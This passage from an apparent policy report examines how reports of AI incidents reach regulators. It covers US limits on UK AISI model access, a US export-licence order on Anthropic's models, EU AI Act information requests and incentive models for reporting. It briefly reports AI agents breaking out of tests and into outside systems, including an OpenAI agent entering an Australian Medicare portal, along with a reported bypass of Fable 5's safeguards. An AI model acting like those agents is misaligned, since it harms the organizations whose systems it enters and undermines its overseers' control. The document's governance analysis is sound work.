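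But China had already become more willing to release audit papers in at least one setting. RPC's *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement* reports that Hong Kong's audit regulator received its first batch from the mainland's finance ministry in December 2020, under a 2019 memorandum. The memorandum predates the Act, but it is only modest evidence that American inspectors would have gained access without the Act, because Hong Kong is part of China and raised much less of a sovereignty problem.

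China also had its own reasons to want credible audits. In 2013 the CSRC said that cooperation would help Chinese companies raise money abroad. But this was just as true in 2015 and 2019, when the PCAOB still had no access, so it does little to explain why China granted access in 2022.

The terms may have mattered more. Beijing obtained inspections in Hong Kong, a promise of reciprocity and special handling of restricted data. Without the full text, outsiders cannot tell how much the Americans conceded. Beijing may also have had less to hide. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which would put their future audits beyond the PCAOB's reach.

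It seems most likely that the threat brought China to an agreement in 2022 and that the concessions made it easier to sign. The earlier case against the auditors supports this. In July 2012, two months after the SEC began proceedings, the CSRC told Deloitte that it wanted to "resolve the deadlock with the SEC". It later released one set of files, the Longtop papers, but it took pressure on the companies to produce general access.

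The threat was credible partly because the law left officials little room to bargain. Once the PCAOB had made its finding and the required years had passed, the SEC had to impose the ban. Congress strengthened the threat in December 2022 by cutting that period from three years to two.

The losses would also have fallen much harder on the Chinese companies than on American investors. The Congressional Research Service counted about 200 of these companies, worth $1.3 trillion, or only about 2.5% of the American market. American investors would have suffered too, and Atkins had warned in 2013 that a forced sale by pension funds could hurt them. But most could have put their money elsewhere, while a Chinese company would have lost its place in the world's largest share market because of a rule it could not change. These companies had strong reason to press Beijing, and some were state-owned.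 The auditors had pleaded with the CSRC for years without success, but they had much less to lose and mattered less to the government.

An international AI agency would not control a market like this, so it would depend on its member governments to exclude a developer from their markets.

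## American and Chinese limits on foreign access to AI models in 2026

In 2026 the White House asked to examine new American AI models before British testers at AISI received them. AISI cannot demand models and relies on developers to volunteer them. In the audit dispute, the United States had objected when another government insisted on reading its companies' files before foreign inspectors could see them.

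### The model that AISI did not receive

The American developer Anthropic makes a series of models called Mythos that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gives them only to approved organizations, which use them to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. AISI tested an early version in April. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that this was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. In June a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had also been given access to Mythos and Fable, a related model with stronger safeguards, before their release, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

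Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK's AISI. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organizations received it, and that AISI had never before missed a major model in this way. At about the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release, according to a Cabinet Office statement in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

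On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the decision.

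| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the release of Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 | 0 |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | 23 |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports the reversal | 40 |
| 12 October | A British minister says AISI is testing the latest models | 41 |

The 17 days between the reports in Politico and the Telegraph are a poor measure of how long AISI went without a model. AISI missed Mythos 5.1 at least 23 days before the public heard of the request, and since it normally tests models before release, the gap began some time in August.

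The reports do not give a date for the White House's request, so it is harder to tell who was responsible for the missing model. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the request led Anthropic to stop the British review. Both accounts may be right. But if the White House did not ask until mid-September, Anthropic had already made its decision, perhaps because it expected such a request or because officials had raised the matter less formally.

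The end of the gap is also unclear. The minister named only one of the models under test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so AISI may have received Mythos 5.1 on day 40, later, or not at all.

### What each side said

A senior American official told Politico that Washington wanted to review new models and make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official also gave a blunter reason, "because they're American companies", and called the review "our policy with every new frontier model".

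AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra may not contradict this, because American officials may have finished their own review before AISI began. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the administration had reviewed Astra voluntarily, according to Al Bayan's *ألتمان*. The American review can last up to 30 days, and the White House does not intend to publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mythos 5.1 was awaiting the same kind of review or whether Washington treated it differently.

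AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a September letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had the model. He also cited the Astra test and said that AISI could still examine models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". This is a fair defence of AISI's access overall, but AISI could hardly know whether Mythos 5.1 was such a jump without testing it.

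Members of Parliament also had difficulty getting information from AISI. On 7 September, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee complained that the committee's July request to meet the institute had not been confirmed until that week (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. This suggests that the government had a say in who received the model, but not that it had refused AISI. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. OpenAI declined to comment on the request.

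The British government avoided criticizing anyone. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A government whose testers depend on goodwill has good reason not to complain when access is refused, so the number of public complaints probably understates how often developers or their home states refuse it.

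Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, went further than the evidence in writing that AISI would not get access to the new models. Washington had reportedly asked for access to be delayed until after an American review. Without a published deadline, though, AISI could not know whether the delay would last a week or until the models were obsolete.

### Access since October

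*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that American developers can again give AISI early access without angering the administration. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for this. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on someone else's technology.

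Cooperation has continued since. On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published a joint review of a July test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. An ordinary customer could not have run those tests, so OpenAI was evidently still giving AISI special access. The summary does not mention whether AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, the kind of access that was in doubt in September.

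Both Astra models took control of AISI's simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organizations to revisit their risk assessments. If Washington had held the models back for months, British organizations would have received that advice later.

Other countries may soon have a stake in AISI's access too. 10 Downing Street announced that Andy Burnham had offered them the institute's expertise ahead of his proposed Manchester Compact. An American request that AISI wait would then also delay every government that relied on it.

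### The licence order of 12 June

The US government can order companies to limit foreign access, not just ask them to. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains on Mondaq. The department used an "is-informed letter", which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a rule for the whole industry.

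The letter treated remote use of a model by a foreigner anywhere in the world as an export. This included use by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from searching for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the weakness "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

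The department eased the order in two steps. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress". He exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the original order, the department removed the restrictions on both models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

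Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide the next day, but Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 only to a limited group of approved American organizations and worked with the government on adding others. In practice, foreign access to Mythos 5 therefore still depended on the US government's approval, even though Anthropic no longer needed a licence.

The order also gave the government a new source of information. Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to notify the government of malicious activity and to collaborate with it on future releases. "Malicious activity" probably refers to people misusing a model and may not cover a break-in that the model carries out on its own. Even so, Anthropic agreed to tell its home government more because its sales were threatened. The reported terms did not require the government to share this information with other countries.

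The legal basis was new and fairly weak. The department relied partly on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule covering items that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual support for this, but they found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner in every country.

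The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software over the internet was not an export if the company transferred no code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate such access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

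The White House may not have relied on the licence order when it made its request about AISI. In June it had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, and OpenAI complied without a licence order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the June request the first preemptive request of its kind.

Such arrangements may not be fully voluntary. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the government had to approve the organizations that could use the most capable Anthropic and OpenAI models. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. A developer that has seen the government cut off a competitor's products within days of their release has an obvious reason to agree to official requests.

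### Whether a licence could cover a safety report

The June order, as Mayer Brown describes it, covered models and access to them. It did not mention incident reports or test results, and no court has decided whether a similar order could cover them. But American export law also controls "technology", which includes information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a controlled item. Some safety reports would contain such information.

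In the invented report on the model that broke into a freight company, a passage explaining how the model got through the faulty connection might help someone build a hacking tool, so the department could plausibly claim authority over it. The department would have a much weaker claim over the length of the break-in or the number of earlier attempts, since nobody needs those details to develop or use anything.

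Full logs are a harder case because they consist largely of what the model wrote and did. Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading, the June order might require a licence when foreigners receive an AI model's outputs remotely. A developer might then need a licence to show an international inspector almost any log. The firm also considered a narrower reading, in which the department was concerned only with outputs that could be used for hacking. Most of a log would then be free of controls, but the part describing the attack might still be restricted.

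Letting inspectors read the logs at the developer's offices, as they can with sensitive nuclear drawings, would not help much. The June order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, so a foreign inspector in San Francisco could need the same licence as one in Geneva.

A government could use this argument to delay a report even without winning in court. Given what happened to Anthropic, the developer's lawyers would probably advise it to ask the government first. Officials could then take several weeks to decide whether the report contained controlled technology. The government would not have to formally refuse to send the report, and it could truthfully say that it was applying its export laws.

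A home state willing to cooperate could deal with this in advance. Lutnick's letter of 26 June shows that the department can exempt named organizations and their foreign employees. A treaty could require every member to grant such an exemption to the agency's inspectors before they ask to see anything. Governments would probably accept that more readily when no particular company was in trouble.

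### Security or national advantage

Protecting Anthropic's business is the least likely motive for the American restrictions. Earlier in 2026, the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first American company it had given that label, and the two were still in court in July. The licence order also cut off Anthropic's customers from its newest products. Washington seems to have treated the models as a national asset without favouring the company that developed them.

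The government had real security reasons for a review. Models that can find unknown flaws in software could do serious damage, and it makes sense to repair important systems before more people can use such models. In June the government acted after somebody found a specific weakness, and it relented after Anthropic had worked on the problem. A government that only wanted to keep foreigners out would have had less reason to let Fable 5 return worldwide within three weeks.

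But the official's remark about American companies concerned the developers' nationality, which does not affect how dangerous a model is. Lutnick combined the two motives when he wrote that the review of Fable 5 would help "strengthen America's leadership in AI". Chatham House also mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. If those reports are right, foreign tests could reveal something about the strength of American cyber weapons, particularly since AISI publishes many of its results.

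The review's scope is weaker evidence of national advantage than it first appears. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the review would cover only models whose developers keep tight control of them. Models that anyone can download seem to need review more, because nobody can withdraw them after release. However, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, citing AISI, put open models four to six months behind the most advanced ones, so officials could reasonably have started with closed models.

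The official's practical explanation, that Washington wanted to secure American systems first, fits both motives. Whether it counts as security or national advantage depends partly on which country's systems one considers. A head start in repairing software would help protect American organizations, but British hospitals and banks would have to wait longer, even though attackers could exploit the same flaws in their systems.

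It seems most likely that security concerns led Washington to want a review, and that its interest in keeping a lead made it more willing to give an ally access last. A few dates would help test this. The security explanation would look strong if AISI received each model on the day the American review ended, and much weaker if AISI waited for weeks after the review while American companies had the model. Neither AISI nor the public can compare these dates as long as the White House keeps its procedure private.

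Outside experts mostly disagreed about how much the delay mattered. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, wrote on LinkedIn that the loss of Mythos 5.1 was just the beginning. He thought it "unserious" for Britain to base its AI strategy on AISI beyond the next two years. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent." He said AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI, the American counterpart that Washington was asking it to wait for.

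### How far the case applies to an international agency

The AISI episode is closer to AI reporting than the nuclear or audit cases are, but an international agency would face a different situation. AISI belongs to the British government, and Washington might worry that British intelligence services would learn from its tests. Washington would probably worry more about an agency whose staff came from many countries, including rivals of the United States.

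AISI's access was also voluntary, so Anthropic broke no rule by withholding Mythos 5.1, and the United States had not promised Britain that AISI would receive it. An agency with a treaty right to access could at least accuse the company's home state of breaking a commitment. Ed Newton-Rex, an AI campaigner, concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory because an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". A British law could make such testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would not by itself override an American export order.

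AISI lacked access to a model, but no developer or government had failed to send it a required report. Access matters to reporting because testers with a model can discover some things that nobody has reported. In August, AISI's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorized actions in the laboratory. Access to models had thus become a second channel for information about dangerous behaviour. Washington interrupted it by asking two companies for a favour, so bypassing the home state's officials did not make the channel reliable.

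Even with access to the model, AISI could not have discovered every past incident. A tester might find that a model tends to break out of closed networks, but the agency would still need the developer's report to learn that it had done so on a particular afternoon and copied a freight company's passwords.

The reversal in October is weak evidence that Washington would cooperate with a global body. In September, when Burnham called for a "single set of global principles and standards", Donald Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. Britain regained its access through private lobbying between two allies, which a new agency could not easily copy. Chatham House found that the administration generally preferred bilateral partnerships to decisions involving all countries.

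Trump opposes global rules, but on 9 October his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. It is unclear how the government would enforce this. If developers comply, Washington will know more about incidents, and the main question will be how much of that information it shares.

### Talks in China

Chinese authorities reportedly held talks in mid-2026 on limiting foreign access to their own country's leading models and on treating leaks as national security offences. It is unclear whether they have since adopted either measure.

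Chinese limits on foreign access would be a considerable change, because many foreign users prefer Chinese models for their open availability. Beijing could not recall models that people had already downloaded, but it could tell developers to keep future models closed, which would also prevent foreign researchers from testing them without permission.

A law against leaking could do more damage to incident reporting, depending on what counted as a leak. A narrow law might protect a model's code and training methods, which most developers already try to keep secret, but a broad one could ban disclosing that a model had escaped from a test. Chinese audit firms had the same problem with the broad category of state secrets.

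Deloitte could nevertheless tell the SEC where its papers had gone. An engineer at an AI developer might not risk sending a similar message to an international agency if the penalty were prison. A criminal law would put pressure on individual employees, rather than on a company with lawyers to negotiate for it, as the American licence order did. Those employees are often the only people outside management who know that an incident happened.

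## Information requests sent directly to AI developers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask an AI developer for information without going through the developer's home state. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce these requests against any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. An international agency would need a second channel like this, but the Commission's works only while the developer wants to sell in Europe and answers truthfully.

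### What the Commission can demand

The powers come from the EU AI Act of 2024. Article 54 requires most developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before they offer a model there, so the Commission can send requests to someone in the EU. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

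| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance | The request states its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Test the model, or appoint outside experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code | The documents are not enough, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
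| 93 | Require safety measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request under Article 91 must also include a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could pay up to €1.2 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

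Testing is potentially the most valuable of these powers, since AISI has to rely on developers' goodwill for the same access. But in September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was still setting up its own secure environments for testing advanced models. An open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to develop ways of verifying those claims, for instance about computing power and test results.

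Article 55 also requires developers to report serious incidents directly to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Commission officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their agents' break-ins before the public knew. This was in July, when the duty to report already existed but the Commission could not yet fine developers for ignoring it.

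Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident narrowly, though. The incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The invented model that copied a freight company's passwords might not qualify, and its two failed attempts to leave the network almost certainly would not. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model and sets a five-day deadline for an initial report. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

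In return, Article 78 obliges the Commission to keep developers' trade secrets and source code confidential, and to ask only for data it strictly needs. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators in other countries if an agreement guarantees adequate secrecy. The article does not mention international agencies, so the Commission might need a new legal basis to share this information with them. An agency that relied on the Commission would also have a new intermediary that could withhold reports. The Commission has little reason to shield an American developer, but it might be more protective of a European one such as France's Mistral.

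### The requests of August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests in the last week of August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more plausible because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had already described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* by 26 August.

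The safety questions covered how developers stop people, or AI itself, from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and what developers do with the evaluators' recommendations. Virkkunen later said the security questions included whether models ran in environments they could not break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Separate requests concerned copyright and training data.

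In August, Virkkunen said the safety requests had not gone to every developer, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. She did not name the recipients, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request. In October, she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

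It is unclear how many companies received requests. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said about ten companies received requests about safety and about twenty received requests about copyright. Euractiv and Mondaq both reported more than thirty for copyright.

It is also debatable how binding the August requests were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that the Commission can fine a developer for not answering only after sending it another request. A developer could therefore probably gain time by not answering. Giving a false answer would be riskier, because the Act allows fines for misleading information.

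The Commission followed up in the autumn with questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin, the AI Office found them insufficient. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that newer models were becoming harder to monitor.

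A Commission spokesperson said in December that both companies had replied and that the Commission was assessing their answers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. Neither the full questions nor the replies are public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the companies left anything out.

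Neither Euractiv nor Bloomberg mentioned a US objection to the requests themselves. The US government may have objected privately, or it may have seen little reason to contest a questionnaire. Bloomberg wrote that formal probes could increase tensions, since Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### Whether the Act covers a failed test

The agents broke into other organizations during tests and internal work, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers cited by Constantin think that its research exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach. Their argument is reasonable, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover tests in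 real-world conditions, but that seems to mean tests planned for those conditions, and nobody planned for these agents to attack outside companies.

The Commission's best reply is that Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. This duty would have little effect if the Commission could never ask what happened during development. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

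If the lawyers are right, the developer in the freight company example might have no obligations to the Commission until it released the model on day 45. The Commission could probably then ask how the developer had assessed the model's risks, and an honest answer would have to mention the break-in. But the answer would come too late to influence the release.

### The Hiroshima Process reports

The Hiroshima Process reporting framework also collects information from companies without going through their home states, but it cannot require them to answer. The G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire in which companies can explain how they follow it. Companies submit their answers directly to the OECD, which publishes them.

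Twenty organizations took part in the first round in 2025. More than half were Japanese or American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and others came from countries such as Canada and Germany. No Chinese developer took part.

The questionnaire has seven sections, which cover how a company identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it discloses about its models, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it funds, and how its work benefits society. Most of the questions concern procedures, so a developer could truthfully describe an excellent system for responding to incidents without mentioning any recent incidents.

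The OECD does not verify the answers, and a company faces no penalty under the framework for leaving something out. Publication provides a modest check, because employees, customers and competitors can read a company's claims and object to any they know are wrong. But hardly anyone outside the company knows what happened in its tests.

Still, an agency can read answers given under the framework without anyone's permission, unlike answers to the EU's confidential requests. It could compare a developer's published description of its incident procedures with what the developer did after a known break-in.

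### How a home state can still interfere

A developer that answers a foreign request may break the law in its home country. China and France both restrict such answers, but their laws cover different requests.

| Law | Who is asking | What information it covers | How a company can answer legally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of China's Data Security Law (2021) | A foreign judicial or law enforcement body | Data stored in China | With approval from the Chinese authorities |
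| Article 1 of France's blocking statute (1968, amended in 1980) | A foreign public authority | Economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information whose disclosure could harm French sovereignty, security, essential economic interests or public order | If a treaty or international agreement allows it |
| Article 1 bis of the same statute | Anyone collecting evidence for foreign court or administrative proceedings | The same kinds of information, even if disclosure would do France no harm | If a treaty, an international agreement or a law in force allows it |

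Article 36 applies to organizations and individuals in China. If the Commission asked a Chinese developer for test logs kept in Beijing, the company would probably need official permission to send them. The article does not define "law enforcement body", so a company could argue that it does not cover a regulator's questionnaire, but few would want to make that argument to their own government. The article would not cover a copy of the logs in a Frankfurt data centre, although other Chinese rules might have prevented the company from moving it there. Like the secrecy rules that delayed the audit files, Article 36 lets officials release information when they choose to.

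The French statute restricts people as well as companies. Article 1 applies to French nationals and residents, and to the managers and staff of any company with an office in France. Article 1 bis applies to anyone, including the person requesting the information. Anyone who breaks either article can face six months in prison and a fine of €18,000.

If an American regulator wrote to Mistral for logs to use in an investigation, Article 1 bis would forbid Mistral to send them directly. It would not block a request from the Commission, because EU law applies in France. Nor would it block an international agency if France had ratified a treaty giving that agency the right to ask, since both French provisions give way to treaties. Without such a treaty, asking a French developer to share information voluntarily could be risky for both the agency and the developer.

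Blocking laws do not always work. In the *Aérospatiale* case of 1987, the US Supreme Court held that France's blocking statute did not stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce evidence. A company can then face a penalty in one country for answering and in the other for refusing. If it earns more in the country requesting the information, it may well answer.

The US government could use export controls instead. If an order like the one against Anthropic in June covered the technical parts of a developer's answer to the EU, the developer would face fines under the Act for obeying its own government, though it might persuade a court that it had not been negligent.

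A home state might find it even easier to keep a model out of Europe. The Commission's powers depend on a developer placing a model on the EU market. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organizations, the Commission probably had little basis for asking about that model, though it could still ask about others that Anthropic sold in the EU. A home state could therefore prevent a request by restricting foreign sales, without any dispute over secrecy, and it would be most likely to restrict the most dangerous models.

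A government can also pressure the European Commission rather than the developer. In August 2025 Trump threatened additional tariffs, and limits on exports of American chips, against countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. The Commission would have to weigh such a threat against the value of one company's answers. If it dropped a request for this reason, the public might never find out, because the requests are confidential.

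### The Medicare break-in

Reports can also arrive late when no home state interferes. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI eventually reported the break-in directly to the Australian government, and no published account suggests that the US government delayed or edited the report.

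The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released by the government on 23 November. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal of another agency, Services Australia, where it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later wrote that the agent had also read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

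| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
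| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI did not know about the break-in for most of this time. It found the incident while reviewing billions of old test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. After recording it, OpenAI took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. During that time the portal still had the flaw, and somebody with worse intentions could have used it.

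Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he accepted it should have shared partial information sooner, and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. A law that punished developers for late reports would therefore have to avoid making it seem safer not to report at all.

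When the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman in early September, Altman did not mention the break-in. Kwon said Altman had not known about it, although others in the company had, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the committee that they could decide for themselves whether to notify the authorities, and said they would welcome a law requiring notification.

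Services Australia added further delays. OpenAI had written to a public inbox for security tips, and staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on the fifth day but classed the incident as low-impact, and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until the ninth. An international agency with one well-staffed address for incident reports could probably have avoided most of that week's delay.

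The messages also show that the victim's government wanted some control over publicity. On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the incident "without mutual agreement". He may, sensibly, have wanted time to repair the system. But a break-in embarrasses both the developer and the organization that failed to notice it, so an agency could not always rely on the victim as a second source of information.

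### What Australia plans to change

Altman declined to attend the hearing on 6 October and sent Kwon to apologize, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reports that a separate Senate inquiry had asked Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear. Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

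The government announced its response on 10 November. It accepted all 18 recommendations from a review by its own agencies and promised a regulator that could penalize developers for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* notes that the government had not released the full review, and that Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

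The parliamentary committee has since published its final report, with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarizes them. The committee wants clear deadlines for incident reports and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers' systems. It also wants to stop regulators from using certain compulsory reports to penalize the company that made them, though regulators could still investigate independently. None of this is law yet, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

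The committee suggested that developers training models abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. This would spare them a separate evaluation in every country. But the American institute might evaluate American developers' models, and Australia would then depend on what the US government was willing to share.

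## Incentives for developers to report and for governments to pass reports on

OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in 83 days after it happened, though no law required the company to do so. An international agency could not count on every developer to report, even that late, or on every government to pass the report on. Comparing what each would lose by reporting with what it would lose by keeping quiet helps to explain which rules might work and why some that look sensible would fail.

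### Two decisions

A developer that reports an incident may lose customers, help its competitors or have to postpone a release. Call this cost c. Concealing the incident is risky too. If q is the chance that somebody finds out and P is the penalty that follows, the developer can expect to lose q times P on average by keeping quiet. It reports if:

c ≤ qP

The government then faces a similar choice. Its cost of passing the report on, k, includes embarrassment, harm to a national champion and the risk of telling rivals something useful. If it withholds the report, there is a chance r that somebody exposes it, and it then suffers a loss L. It may also get a benefit B for passing the report on, such as fewer audits. It forwards the report if:

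k ≤ rL + B

The agency receives the report only if both conditions hold.

In a hypothetical example, a developer would lose 10 by reporting an incident, and a concealed incident has a 0.2 chance of being discovered. If the penalty for concealment is 40, the developer expects to lose 8 by concealing the incident, so it conceals it. If the penalty is 60, it expects to lose 12, so it reports. The government would lose 30 by forwarding the report and 200 if it were exposed for withholding it, and it gets no benefit for cooperating. If the chance of exposure is 0.1, the government expects to lose 20 by withholding the report, so it withholds it. If the chance is 0.25, it expects to lose 50, so it forwards the report.

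| Developer's penalty | Government's chance of exposure | Developer | Government | Agency receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 | Conceals (8 against 10) | Has nothing to forward | Nothing |
| 60 | 0.1 | Reports (12 against 10) | Withholds (20 against 30) | Nothing |
| 40 | 0.25 | Conceals (8 against 10) | Has nothing to forward | Nothing |
| 60 | 0.25 | Reports (12 against 10) | Forwards (50 against 30) | The report |

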